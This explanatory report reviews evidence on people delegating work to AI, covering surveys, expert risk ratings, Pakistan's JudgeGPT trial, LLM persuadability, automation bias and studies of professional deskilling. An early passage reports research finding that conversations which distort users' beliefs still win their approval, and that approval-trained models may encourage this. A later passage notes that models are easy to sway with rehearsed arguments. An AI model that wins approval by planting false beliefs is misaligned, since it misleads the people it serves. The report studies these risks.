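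Users' claims about the effects of AI are harder to check than whether they use it. Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of their conversations. The people who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and felt that their skills were becoming more valuable. Anthropic can confirm from the logs that they delegate, but not that their skills have grown. These users had also chosen to use Claude often and to answer the survey, so people who had a bad experience and gave up are missing.

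Approval ratings are similarly misleading. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. Users who had adopted a false belief also rated the conversation favorably, whereas those who had acted against their values rated it poorly, often because they regretted what they had done. People can apparently report harms they notice, but a false belief feels true to the person who holds it. AI companies that train models to win approval may therefore encourage these harms. In a test with 360 prompts, a model that Anthropic uses to predict people's preferences neither favored nor discouraged disempowering answers.

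People can also delegate more work than they have time to check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even staff outside technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. An employee there who says she checks her agents' work probably means that she reads part of it or a summary. Some employees build tools to keep track of their agents instead. Business Today reported that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the next spring. Few workplaces resemble Anthropic, but any office that ran as many agents per person would face the same limit.

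### How experts rate the risk

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how harmful 24 risks from AI were likely to be over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). One of the risks was loss of human agency, meaning that people delegate important decisions to AI or lose the ability to make them. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, see what the others wrote, and may then revise their own ratings.

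Experts divided their probability among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. They considered one future in which companies and governments carry on as they are, and another in which they adopt practical safety measures.

The panel rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information as the five most severe risks. Loss of human agency was not among them, but the panel gave each of the 24 risks, including this one, more than a 5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, even with practical safety measures.

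There are reasons not to take this startling figure literally. If the 24 risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The risks overlap, so the total implied by the ratings is lower, but it is still very high. The figures are also averages, which a few experts giving very high answers can raise a lot when most answers are low. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

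The threshold for a catastrophe is also lower than it sounds. A faulty AI system that cost the world's banks $100 billion would qualify, even if people switched it off the next day and recovered. An expert could expect overreliance on AI to cause losses of that size without expecting it to lead to a point of no return.

The ranking is more informative than the percentages, because experts who tend to give high numbers would do so for all 24 risks. But delegation's rank may understate how dangerous the panel thought it was. Competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and states to deploy AI before it is safe, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity. Kulveit and colleagues consider the same pressure a main reason people would hand over control, so some experts may have counted part of the danger of delegation under competitive dynamics.

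## Experiments on whether people check what AI gives them

Surveys and chat logs can show that people delegate to AI, but they rarely show whether people would notice its mistakes. Experiments are better at showing this because researchers control who gets the AI or what it tells them. One of the largest, in Pakistan's trial courts, is the best evidence so far that delegating to AI can help and that training can influence what people delegate.

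### The JudgeGPT trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and about 2.3 million cases were pending there in 2024. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes how the researchers and the country's judicial academy built JudgeGPT, an assistant for trial judges that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, a search program picks the ten most relevant passages from about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the sources.

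The researchers enrolled 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, and assigned them at random to three groups.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Prompts per judge after 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | More than 200 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | Fewer than 50 |
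| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | None |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. Judges learned which tasks suit a language model, saw examples of bad answers, and practiced checking JudgeGPT's answers against the sources. The groups differ in size because the academy wanted most judges to get this course.

Access alone led to fairly little use, as the table shows. But many judges in the control group also used AI. In a follow-up survey, 55% of them said they used generative AI for work at least once or twice a week, and the figure was about 13 points higher among judges with targeted training. The trial therefore measures what JudgeGPT and the course added when many judges were already using other AI tools.

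### Whether the courts worked faster or better

Pakistan publishes its court statistics by district, so Mehmood and his colleagues compared districts rather than individual judges, using the share of each district's judges who had been in the first wave of targeted training, in March 2024. Their main estimate is that a district where 20% of judges were in this wave resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024 than it would have if none had been, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200 cases.

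This estimate is less reliable than the random assignment of judges suggests. The share of trained judges in a district depends partly on how many volunteered, and districts with many volunteers may differ from others. The researchers found no significant differences between them before the trial, which reduces this concern. The court statistics also end before February 2025, when the general-training and control groups started, so the extra cases cannot be used to tell whether the training mattered or access alone would have been enough.

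The effect is also surprisingly large. If training 20% of the judges adds 6.3%, training all of them would add about 32%, so each trained judge would have to resolve nearly a third more cases while sending JudgeGPT about five prompts a week. In the paper's summary statistics, the maximum share of trained judges is 48, though a share cannot exceed 1. If the mistake is in the data and not just the table, a few districts could be distorting the result.

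Appeals are one measure of whether faster rulings were worse. There were about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases, and this rate hardly changed. But appeals can take years to decide in Pakistan's higher courts, so it is too early to know how many of the rulings will be overturned.

Mehmood and colleagues also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the courses. Another OpenAI model compared pairs of opinions by the same judge, without being told which was later. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated 90 of the pairs agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

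The improvement is statistically weak, and judges submitted the opinions as coursework, so they may have chosen their better ones. A language model may also favor prose that a language model has polished. The opinions did not become measurably shorter, harder to read or thinner in legal argument. The trial found no evidence that JudgeGPT made rulings worse, but none of its measures would reliably detect a well-written ruling that reached the wrong result.

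The trial also contains some evidence on dependence. In March 2025, 692 of the 1,326 people with accounts used JudgeGPT. By May 2026, only 234 of 1,531 did, and the number of prompts had fallen by almost 90%. Most judges could evidently do without this assistant, but they may have switched to a better model rather than gone back to working without AI. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, today's models write better and hallucinate less than GPT-4, and should produce larger gains.

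Courts have a strong financial reason to try such tools. Mehmood and his colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved $38.50 that Pakistan would otherwise have spent on additional judges. This figure relies on the uncertain estimate of extra cases and leaves out the cost of building the tool and supporting its users. But running JudgeGPT cost about $64,000 over 27 months, so it could pay for itself even if the real effect were much smaller.

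### How the researchers measured delegation

A language model classified judges' main intentions when using JudgeGPT, based on the prompts in their chat logs but not the replies. In nearly 60% of prompts, the judge asked for information, such as how long someone has to file a claim. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted JudgeGPT to write the text, for example an order acquitting a defendant.

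Another fifth were what the researchers call substantive delegation. The judge gave JudgeGPT the facts of a case and little guidance, and left it to choose the outcome, work out the reasoning or write the opinion. One judge asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. A judge who signs the answer to such a request without examining it is delegating at the third level.

A few judges account for much of the substantive delegation. It made up 18% of a judge's conversations with JudgeGPT on average, but 12.5% or less for half of the judges. Direct requests for a ruling on who should win made up about 8% on average, and less than 1% for half of the judges.

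Judges with targeted training used JudgeGPT more for improving and summarizing text than judges who had only the general course, and less for open legal questions, where hallucinations are more likely and answers take longer to verify. They also seemed more inclined to decide a case first and then have JudgeGPT carry out the decision. Mehmood and colleagues show this last effect in a chart without stating its size, and they do not claim that substantive delegation became less common.

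The number of risky requests could also rise even if their share falls. Suppose a judge without targeted training sends 50 prompts and delegates the substance in 20% of them, or 10 prompts. If training halves that share but the judge now sends 200 prompts, the number doubles to 20. A court that wants to limit this kind of delegation has to track both the number and the share.

The classification also depends on what judges typed, which does not show how they used the answers. A judge who asks who should win may already have a view and want to test it. Another may ask a seemingly harmless question about a filing deadline, accept a wrong answer and dismiss a valid claim. The logs are therefore good evidence that training can influence what people ask for, but much weaker evidence about whether they check the answers.

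### When a model weighs both sides' arguments

If a judge asks a model who should win, the answer may depend on which side argued more skillfully. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) designed an experiment to measure this, using 15 cases that had divided appeal judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Because competent experts disagreed about these cases, there is no agreed right answer to compare a model's answer with.

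The researchers had some language models act as advocates and write arguments of varying quality for each side. Other models acted as judges and decided the case after receiving the facts and both sides' arguments. Because the facts and the law stayed the same, the researchers could see how much the verdict depended on the advocate.

Suppose such a model decides the widow's pension case 100 times with a strong advocate for her and a weak one for the pensions office, and she wins 70 times. In another 100 runs with the advocates' strengths reversed, she wins 40 times. These invented numbers illustrate persuadability, because the quality of the advocates changes her chance of winning by 30 percentage points. If a judge defers to the model, her chance of winning in court changes by the same amount.

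Some openness to persuasion is desirable. Suttle and Lillis stress that parties have a right to a hearing, which would be pointless before a judge whom no argument could move. But it matters which features of an argument persuade the model, so the experiment also tests the order of the arguments and separates their legal content from their rhetoric. The system is working if the widow wins because her advocate found a better precedent, but not if she wins because the model read her argument last.

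Suttle and Lillis review earlier research which found that larger models, and models built to reason before they answer, are harder to persuade. It also found that models are easier to persuade on matters of judgment than on matters of fact. This is a reason for particular caution about difficult cases, which often depend on judgment. Most trial work involves disputed facts and witnesses, whereas these experiments give the model a finished summary of the facts.

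Human judges are swayed by good advocates too, so a persuadable model is not necessarily worse than the judge it advises. But if the model is publicly available, a law firm could test 50 versions of a brief on it and file whichever wins most often, which it cannot do with a human judge. If hundreds of judges use the same model, a trick that works on it will work in all their courts, whereas human judges have different weaknesses. A judge could reduce the danger by forming a view before consulting the model, and by asking it twice with the arguments in opposite order.

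### Automation bias and "cognitive surrender"

How much a model's weaknesses matter depends on how readily people accept its answers. Psychologists studied this long before language models existed, and much of the early research concerned pilots and their instruments. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on automated systems. Researchers divide the resulting errors into omissions and commissions. A pensions official makes an error of omission if she overlooks an underpaid widow because the software raised no alert. She makes an error of commission if she stops a payment because the software wrongly reports that the widow has died, even though a letter from the widow is on her desk.

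Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that chatbots encourage what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person stops working out an answer and adopts the AI's answer as their own. This is broader than the delegation involved in using a calculator, where the person hands over one step and keeps thinking about the problem.

They tested this with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

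People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved, including those where they could have consulted the chatbot but didn't. It includes the third experiment, in which some participants received money and feedback.

| | No AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
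|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure exaggerates the harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, so many of those who followed it would have been wrong anyway. A better measure is the 14.3-point drop in correct answers, from 45.8% to 31.5%. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles it got wrong. If it had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, it lowered the share of correct answers by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points, on those where they did.

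People with the chatbot also did better overall, even though about half of its answers were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they would solve about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. A right answer from the chatbot raised their score by 25.2 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 14.3. If p is the share of its answers that are right, access helps when

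25.2p > 14.3(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 36%. Accepting a model's answers too readily can therefore be a problem and still leave people better off on average. The average is a poor guide when errors cost more than right answers gain. A lawyer who saves an hour on each of 20 briefs may still regret it if the next one costs her client the case.

More worryingly, the chatbot raised people's confidence by more than their accuracy. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, while accuracy rose by only about 5 points. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after each puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. People who feel sure have little reason to check, so this confidence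 could make errors harder to catch later.

These results fit cognitive surrender, but they do not prove that people stopped thinking. Someone who considers the chatbot's explanation and finds it convincing will give the same wrong answer as someone who copies the answer without reading the explanation. A reason to read the explanation would help people who skip it, but anyone convinced by a bad explanation needs a way to test it.

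### What made people check more

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit reduced the share of puzzles that people solved without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). Giving lawyers more time may therefore not be enough to make them check what AI gives them.

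Money and feedback worked better. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

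Even so, they followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers. The table also suggests that money and feedback did not reduce how much wrong answers hurt performance. Without these incentives, the share of puzzles people solved was about 12 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone. With them, the gap was about 19 points, because people improved more when working alone than when the chatbot was wrong. This comparison is rough because each participant did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it is a reason not to assume that incentives solve the problem.

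The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which matters when applying the result. Courts can fine lawyers who don't check, but they cannot tell a lawyer within seconds that her argument was wrong. Programmers are in a better position because a failed test quickly shows that something is wrong.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it. Those who did well on a short intelligence test resisted its wrong answers more often in the first experiment, but not noticeably in the second. Neither result is strong evidence about professional expertise, because the participants came from a university laboratory and an online panel, and questions such as working out the price of a ball require no professional training. An experienced judge would probably recognize a false statement about a law she applies every week, but she would have less of an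 advantage with an invented precedent, which even an expert has to look up.

It is also hard to tell from these experiments whether warnings work on their own. The targeted course in Pakistan both warned judges about hallucinations and had them practice checking, and the trial did not separate the two. Court cases give some reason to doubt that warnings are enough, since lawyers have filed invented citations at firms whose rules required them to verify everything. Practice may matter because it gives people something specific to do, such as opening the footnote, rather than being warned only to be careful.

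### From short puzzles to years of practice

Experiments with planted errors are good for establishing cause and effect. Shaw and Nave randomly chose which answers would be wrong, so the drop in accuracy must come from the chatbot rather than from the kind of people who use it. Such experiments also let researchers count the errors people missed, which is impossible in most real work because nobody knows how many errors there were.

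These experiments are a poor guide to how often professionals miss errors in their own work. Lawyers have more reason to check, because an error can lose them a client, while a participant who got a puzzle wrong lost at most a few cents and a lottery ticket. Lawyers also have colleagues, opponents and databases that can catch the error, which the experiments leave out. However, participants had only seven short puzzles to think about, and a lawyer with a 40-page draft and a deadline may check less carefully than they did.

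Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they are in much real work. Suppose a lawyer takes five minutes to check an answer. If half of the answers are wrong, she finds an error for every 10 minutes of checking. If one in 200 is wrong, she needs almost 17 hours to find one, and she may reasonably decide to stop checking. She would still pass on far fewer errors than the people in the experiment. If she checked none of 1,000 answers from the more accurate model, she would pass on 5 errors. If she used the model that is wrong half the time and accepted 80% of its 500 wrong answers, she would pass on 400.

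Better models can reduce both the number of mistakes and the amount of checking people do. This is fine as long as the model stays reliable and no single error is disastrous. But if the model gets worse after an update, is given a kind of case it handles poorly, or has a harmful tendency that seldom shows, the people who were supposed to notice may have stopped checking years earlier. A half-hour experiment cannot show this decline in checking, because participants have no time to get used to a model that is nearly always right.

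A short experiment also cannot show how people's checking changes as they learn an assistant's weaknesses. After a year with the same assistant, a judge might know that it summarizes documents well but invents precedents about land disputes, and check accordingly. The JudgeGPT trial lasted long enough for judges to learn this, but nobody planted errors in the assistant's output, so the trial cannot show whether the judges became more or less likely to catch them.

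A judicial academy could combine the two methods by giving judges two sets of practice cases each year, one in which some of the assistant's answers contain known errors and one to solve without the assistant. If judges caught fewer errors each year but did as well as before on their own, they would have stopped checking. If they also did worse on their own, they would be losing the ability to check as well.

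## Studies of whether professionals lose skill

A lawyer who has a model write all her briefs may still be able to write one herself, may have lost the ability, or may never have acquired it because she joined the firm after it started using the model. "Deskilling" usually covers both losing a skill and failing to acquire it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" only for experts who stop practicing and get worse, and "never-skilling" for novices who never get good.

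If a firm has to do without its AI model, someone who has only stopped using a skill can start again at once, someone who has lost it needs retraining, and someone who never had it has to be trained from the start. All three may produce similar work with the model, so researchers have to test them without it to tell them apart.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They gave 52 mostly junior programmers 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for handling several tasks at once. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, and none knew Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that saw their code and would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The quiz had 14 questions, according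 to DevClass (2026).

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.01). AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Anthropic, whose fellows program supported the research, had weighted the quiz toward debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to oversee AI-written code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned to debug.

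Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
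| Began by asking AI a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had AI check the code and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who worked without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and better programmers may ask better questions, so the higher scores may not mean that asking for explanations protects learning. To find out, researchers would have to assign the ways of working at random, in much larger groups.

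*How does AI impact skill formation?*, by the software developer Goedecke, questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as many readers had assumed. The trial does not show that AI users were slower. It also measured what people remembered minutes after first using Trio, while a programmer at work would use the library for months and might catch up. Anthropic acknowledges that the quiz may not predict long-term skill.

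### Puzzles and programming contests

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask AI for help. People asked for help more often when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and predictions based on their work with AI overestimated how well they would do alone.

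People who find puzzles hard probably ask for more help, which could explain part of this. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated each person's ability before and after AI separately, and found that it grew more in people who had put more effort into solving puzzles themselves. Their result about predictions matters for employers because a law firm that judges its juniors by briefs they wrote with a model, for example, could miss that they are not learning.

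*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two leading international contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, the ICPC, those whose practice had shifted further toward AI performed better without it than those whose practice had shifted less.

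One explanation is that the same tool helps people who use it to practice more and harms those who use it to avoid practice. If so, contests that ban AI would select people who had learned the skill. The records can't confirm this, because ambitious programmers differ from others in many ways besides how they use AI. But the records suggest that an employer could find out who has learned by testing people without the model.

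### Law students who used AI first

A trial at the University of Minnesota is the best evidence against a general claim that AI prevents learning. Four law professors there gave about 100 second- and third-year students a problem in an unfamiliar area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four tasks:

1. Students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo that combined five sources into a single legal rule. A random half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
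2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a client's case without AI, but with the first memo at hand.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The professors had predicted that students who used AI would understand the rule less well, but the multiple-choice questions did not show this. The students who had used AI also did better on the client's case, which everyone worked on without it.

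Minnesota Law takes this as a sign that early access to AI strengthened the students' independent reasoning. But the students could consult their first memos while working on the case, and those who had used Gemini had better memos, so they may have reasoned no better than the others. The closed-book questions are a cleaner test of what the students had learned. They showed only that AI did no measurable harm, and six questions are too few to detect a small loss.

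In the last task, weak memos tended to improve and strong ones to get worse, as Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* also reports. Some of this would happen without AI, because a memo that earned a high grade partly by luck will usually get a lower one next time. Every student used Gemini for the revision, so the trial can't separate the effect of luck from the effect of Gemini.

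The results from Minnesota and the Trio trial may differ because the tasks were different. A good summary can help someone understand a legal rule, but people learn to debug largely by getting stuck and working out why. The law students also had time to read the sources, while the programmers had been urged to hurry. In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School calls the evidence "complicated". He contrasts Minnesota's result with a Cornell study in which students who used AI on one task did worse on later ones and gave up sooner.

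None of these experiments lasted long enough to test the professors' concern that lawyers who delegate for years may lose, or never develop, the ability "to sit with a hard question".

### Doctors who had AI and worked without it

Colonoscopy lets researchers compare experts' unaided work before and after they start using AI. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

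Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers used the AI only on certain dates, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in about three months before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of the 648 patients (22.4%) they examined without AI in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

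The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time, so the loss of a fifth of their detection rate in three months may have had other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in ways they did not record, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers a major concern. She also points out that nobody recorded how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find.

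The drop also varied among doctors and centers. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have been about 26%. Rates fell most at centers where they had been high to begin with, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, whatever happens in between.

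Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less attentive even when using AI. Loss of unaided skill cannot explain this figure on its own.

Two other studies found no decline.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| When researchers measured unaided work | While doctors used AI on other days | After AI was removed | While some rooms had AI and others did not |
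| Measure | Adenomas | Polyps of 5 mm or more | Adenomas |
| Result | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 29.7% before, 30.0% after | No decline over three years |

The Norwegian figures come from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 5,013 examinations. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. These results are compatible with a true drop to about 23%, so they rule out a very large loss but not a moderate one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone.

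If so, the Polish doctors still had their skill but were using it less. Three months is a short time to forget something practiced for decades, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. That would resemble the over-reliance seen within a single task in experiments, except that it carried over to examinations without AI.

The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), makes even a temporary loss of skill look less general. The hospital used AI throughout, but doctors who had good detection rates at the start kept improving at detection without AI's help, and the others did not change, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). But the study covered one hospital, and ordinary improvement over three years could have hidden some loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an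 October 2026 review of clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Whether the results apply to lawyers, officials and programmers

The colonoscopy system marks a picture that the doctor is already examining. A language model can take over the reading, the reasoning and the writing, so a lawyer who delegates a brief gets much less practice than a doctor who uses the system. The Polish doctors also did 47% of their later examinations without AI, whereas few lawyers or programmers have a schedule that makes them work without it every other day.

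The reassuring results from Norway and Japan are therefore weak evidence that lawyers who stop drafting will keep their skills. The Polish result doesn't easily apply to lawyers either. Spotting a small growth on a moving image depends on sustained attention, while a lawyer deciding whether a judgment supports her client can stop, reread it and ask a colleague.

None of these studies compares how well practicing lawyers, officials or experienced programmers work unaided before and after years of using a language model. Anthropic thinks AI may speed up work people already know how to do while also hindering them from learning new skills. If so, a firm could seem to be doing well for as long as its experienced staff stay.

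### Why the lost skills might not matter

People have let machines take over many skills without regretting it. Pension clerks no longer add up columns by hand, and nobody thinks they have lost control of the pensions. They can still judge whether a total is plausible because they know which payments it should include and roughly how large it should be.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such reassuring comparisons assume people keep learning their profession however much their tools change. A clerk with a calculator still had to decide what to add, and learned the pension rules by doing it. If a model makes that decision too, she may never learn them. According to the paper, a failure to train the next generation could go unnoticed because data on AI adoption mostly show people using skills they already have. The paper doesn't claim that such a failure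 is already happening on a large scale.

A better argument is that checking will become the skill that matters. Programmers may not need to remember the exact form of a command if they can tell whether the code does what it should. Some checks, such as looking up a citation, are also easy to teach. But recognizing that a brief has missed the best argument requires much of the knowledge needed to write the brief. The Texas Lawbook asks whether editing AI drafts can teach a young lawyer what a partner learned by struggling through hundreds of her own.

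The Trio trial gives some reason to doubt that people learn by reviewing, since AI users fell furthest behind in debugging, a skill that reviewers need. Those who had AI repeatedly check and fix their code scored lowest. But programmers who questioned the assistant about its code did well, so people may learn by reviewing if they work to understand what they review.

Training might also restore skills that people have lost. The Norwegian doctors' skill after AI was removed is encouraging, although they may not have lost any. Each year, a ministry could test its officials without the model, and a judicial academy could test judges the same way. Both could retrain people whose skills have declined. Training will probably take longer for people who never had the skill.

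Tools could prevent some of the loss of skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking makes them hand over less of it to an assistant. Only a later test without the assistant can show whether they also keep more skill.

### Where future reviewers would come from

Most reviewers were once juniors themselves. Cline (*Who learns to think like a lawyer*, 2026) argues that lawyers gain expertise by drafting, researching and learning how sure to be when the law is unclear, and that AI disrupts all three. The professional rules that make lawyers answerable for their work depend on new lawyers continuing to learn these skills.

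Suppose a profession has 1,000 reviewers, each of whom spends eight years as a junior and then 25 as a reviewer. About 40 reviewers retire each year. If half of all juniors become reviewers, firms have to hire 80 juniors a year to replace those who retire. If firms hired fewer, a shortage of reviewers would only begin to appear about eight years later.

Firms now halve their hiring to 40. The number of reviewers stays the same for eight years, because people already in training keep qualifying. After that, only 20 qualify each year while 40 retire. If firms go back to hiring 80 as soon as the number starts to fall, the new juniors still need eight years to qualify, and the profession shrinks to 840 reviewers in the meantime. If firms never go back, it shrinks to 500.

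The profession could reduce the shortage of reviewers by promoting a larger share of juniors, keeping reviewers past retirement age or recruiting from abroad. AI might also let each reviewer handle more work, though at the software company that doubled its output, the people available to read the extra work couldn't keep up. But if juniors who trained with AI qualified without learning to find faults, the shortage would be worse than one would estimate by counting reviewers.

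Whether firms are cutting junior jobs because of AI is disputed. The Next Web writes that companies are already hiring fewer juniors, but hiring also falls when borrowing is expensive or when firms have hired too many people. A smaller share of juniors also doesn't have to mean fewer juniors, as Anthropic's growth shows. To show that AI is the cause, researchers would have to compare similar jobs that differ in how much of the work AI can do, and rule out that those jobs were already declining. To predict a shortage of reviewers, they would also have to find out how many juniors are learning to work without an AI model, which employment figures don't record.

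## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn or paused

When a regulator, a company or a government withdraws a model, researchers can see whether its users go back to doing the work themselves. What researchers can conclude depends on what replaces the model. If the ministry stops using its model to set the heating allowance but installs a competitor's model the same week, it has changed its supplier, and its officials still don't calculate the allowance. The ministry shows that it can do without a model only if its officials calculate the allowance themselves for a few months. If the model's developer stops training the next version for a month, the ministry may not notice.

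In most known episodes, users changed models or a developer paused its own work. Hardly any involved a return to working without AI.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT and short outages

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order for OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting its training data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored their access on April 28 after adding an age check and a form for people who did not want it to train on their data.

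In a 2023 paper on Italy's ChatGPT ban, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 GitHub programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. If that was the whole effect, each Italian programmer lost about one day's work in four weeks.

Programmers may have recovered by getting around the block on ChatGPT rather than by going back to programming unaided, since Italians also began using more tools that hide a user's location. In a later paper on more than 36,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky instead found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first paper's 50% drop is therefore a shaky estimate. It is also out of date, because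 ChatGPT was then four months old and wrote short pieces of code for people to copy, whereas agents now write whole changes.

Outages are useful to researchers because they happen more often than bans and affect all users at once. Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied the stock market during ChatGPT outages and found that investors traded less, particularly in companies that had just released news. Some investors had apparently been using ChatGPT to interpret the news, and did not fully replace it with their own reading while it was down.

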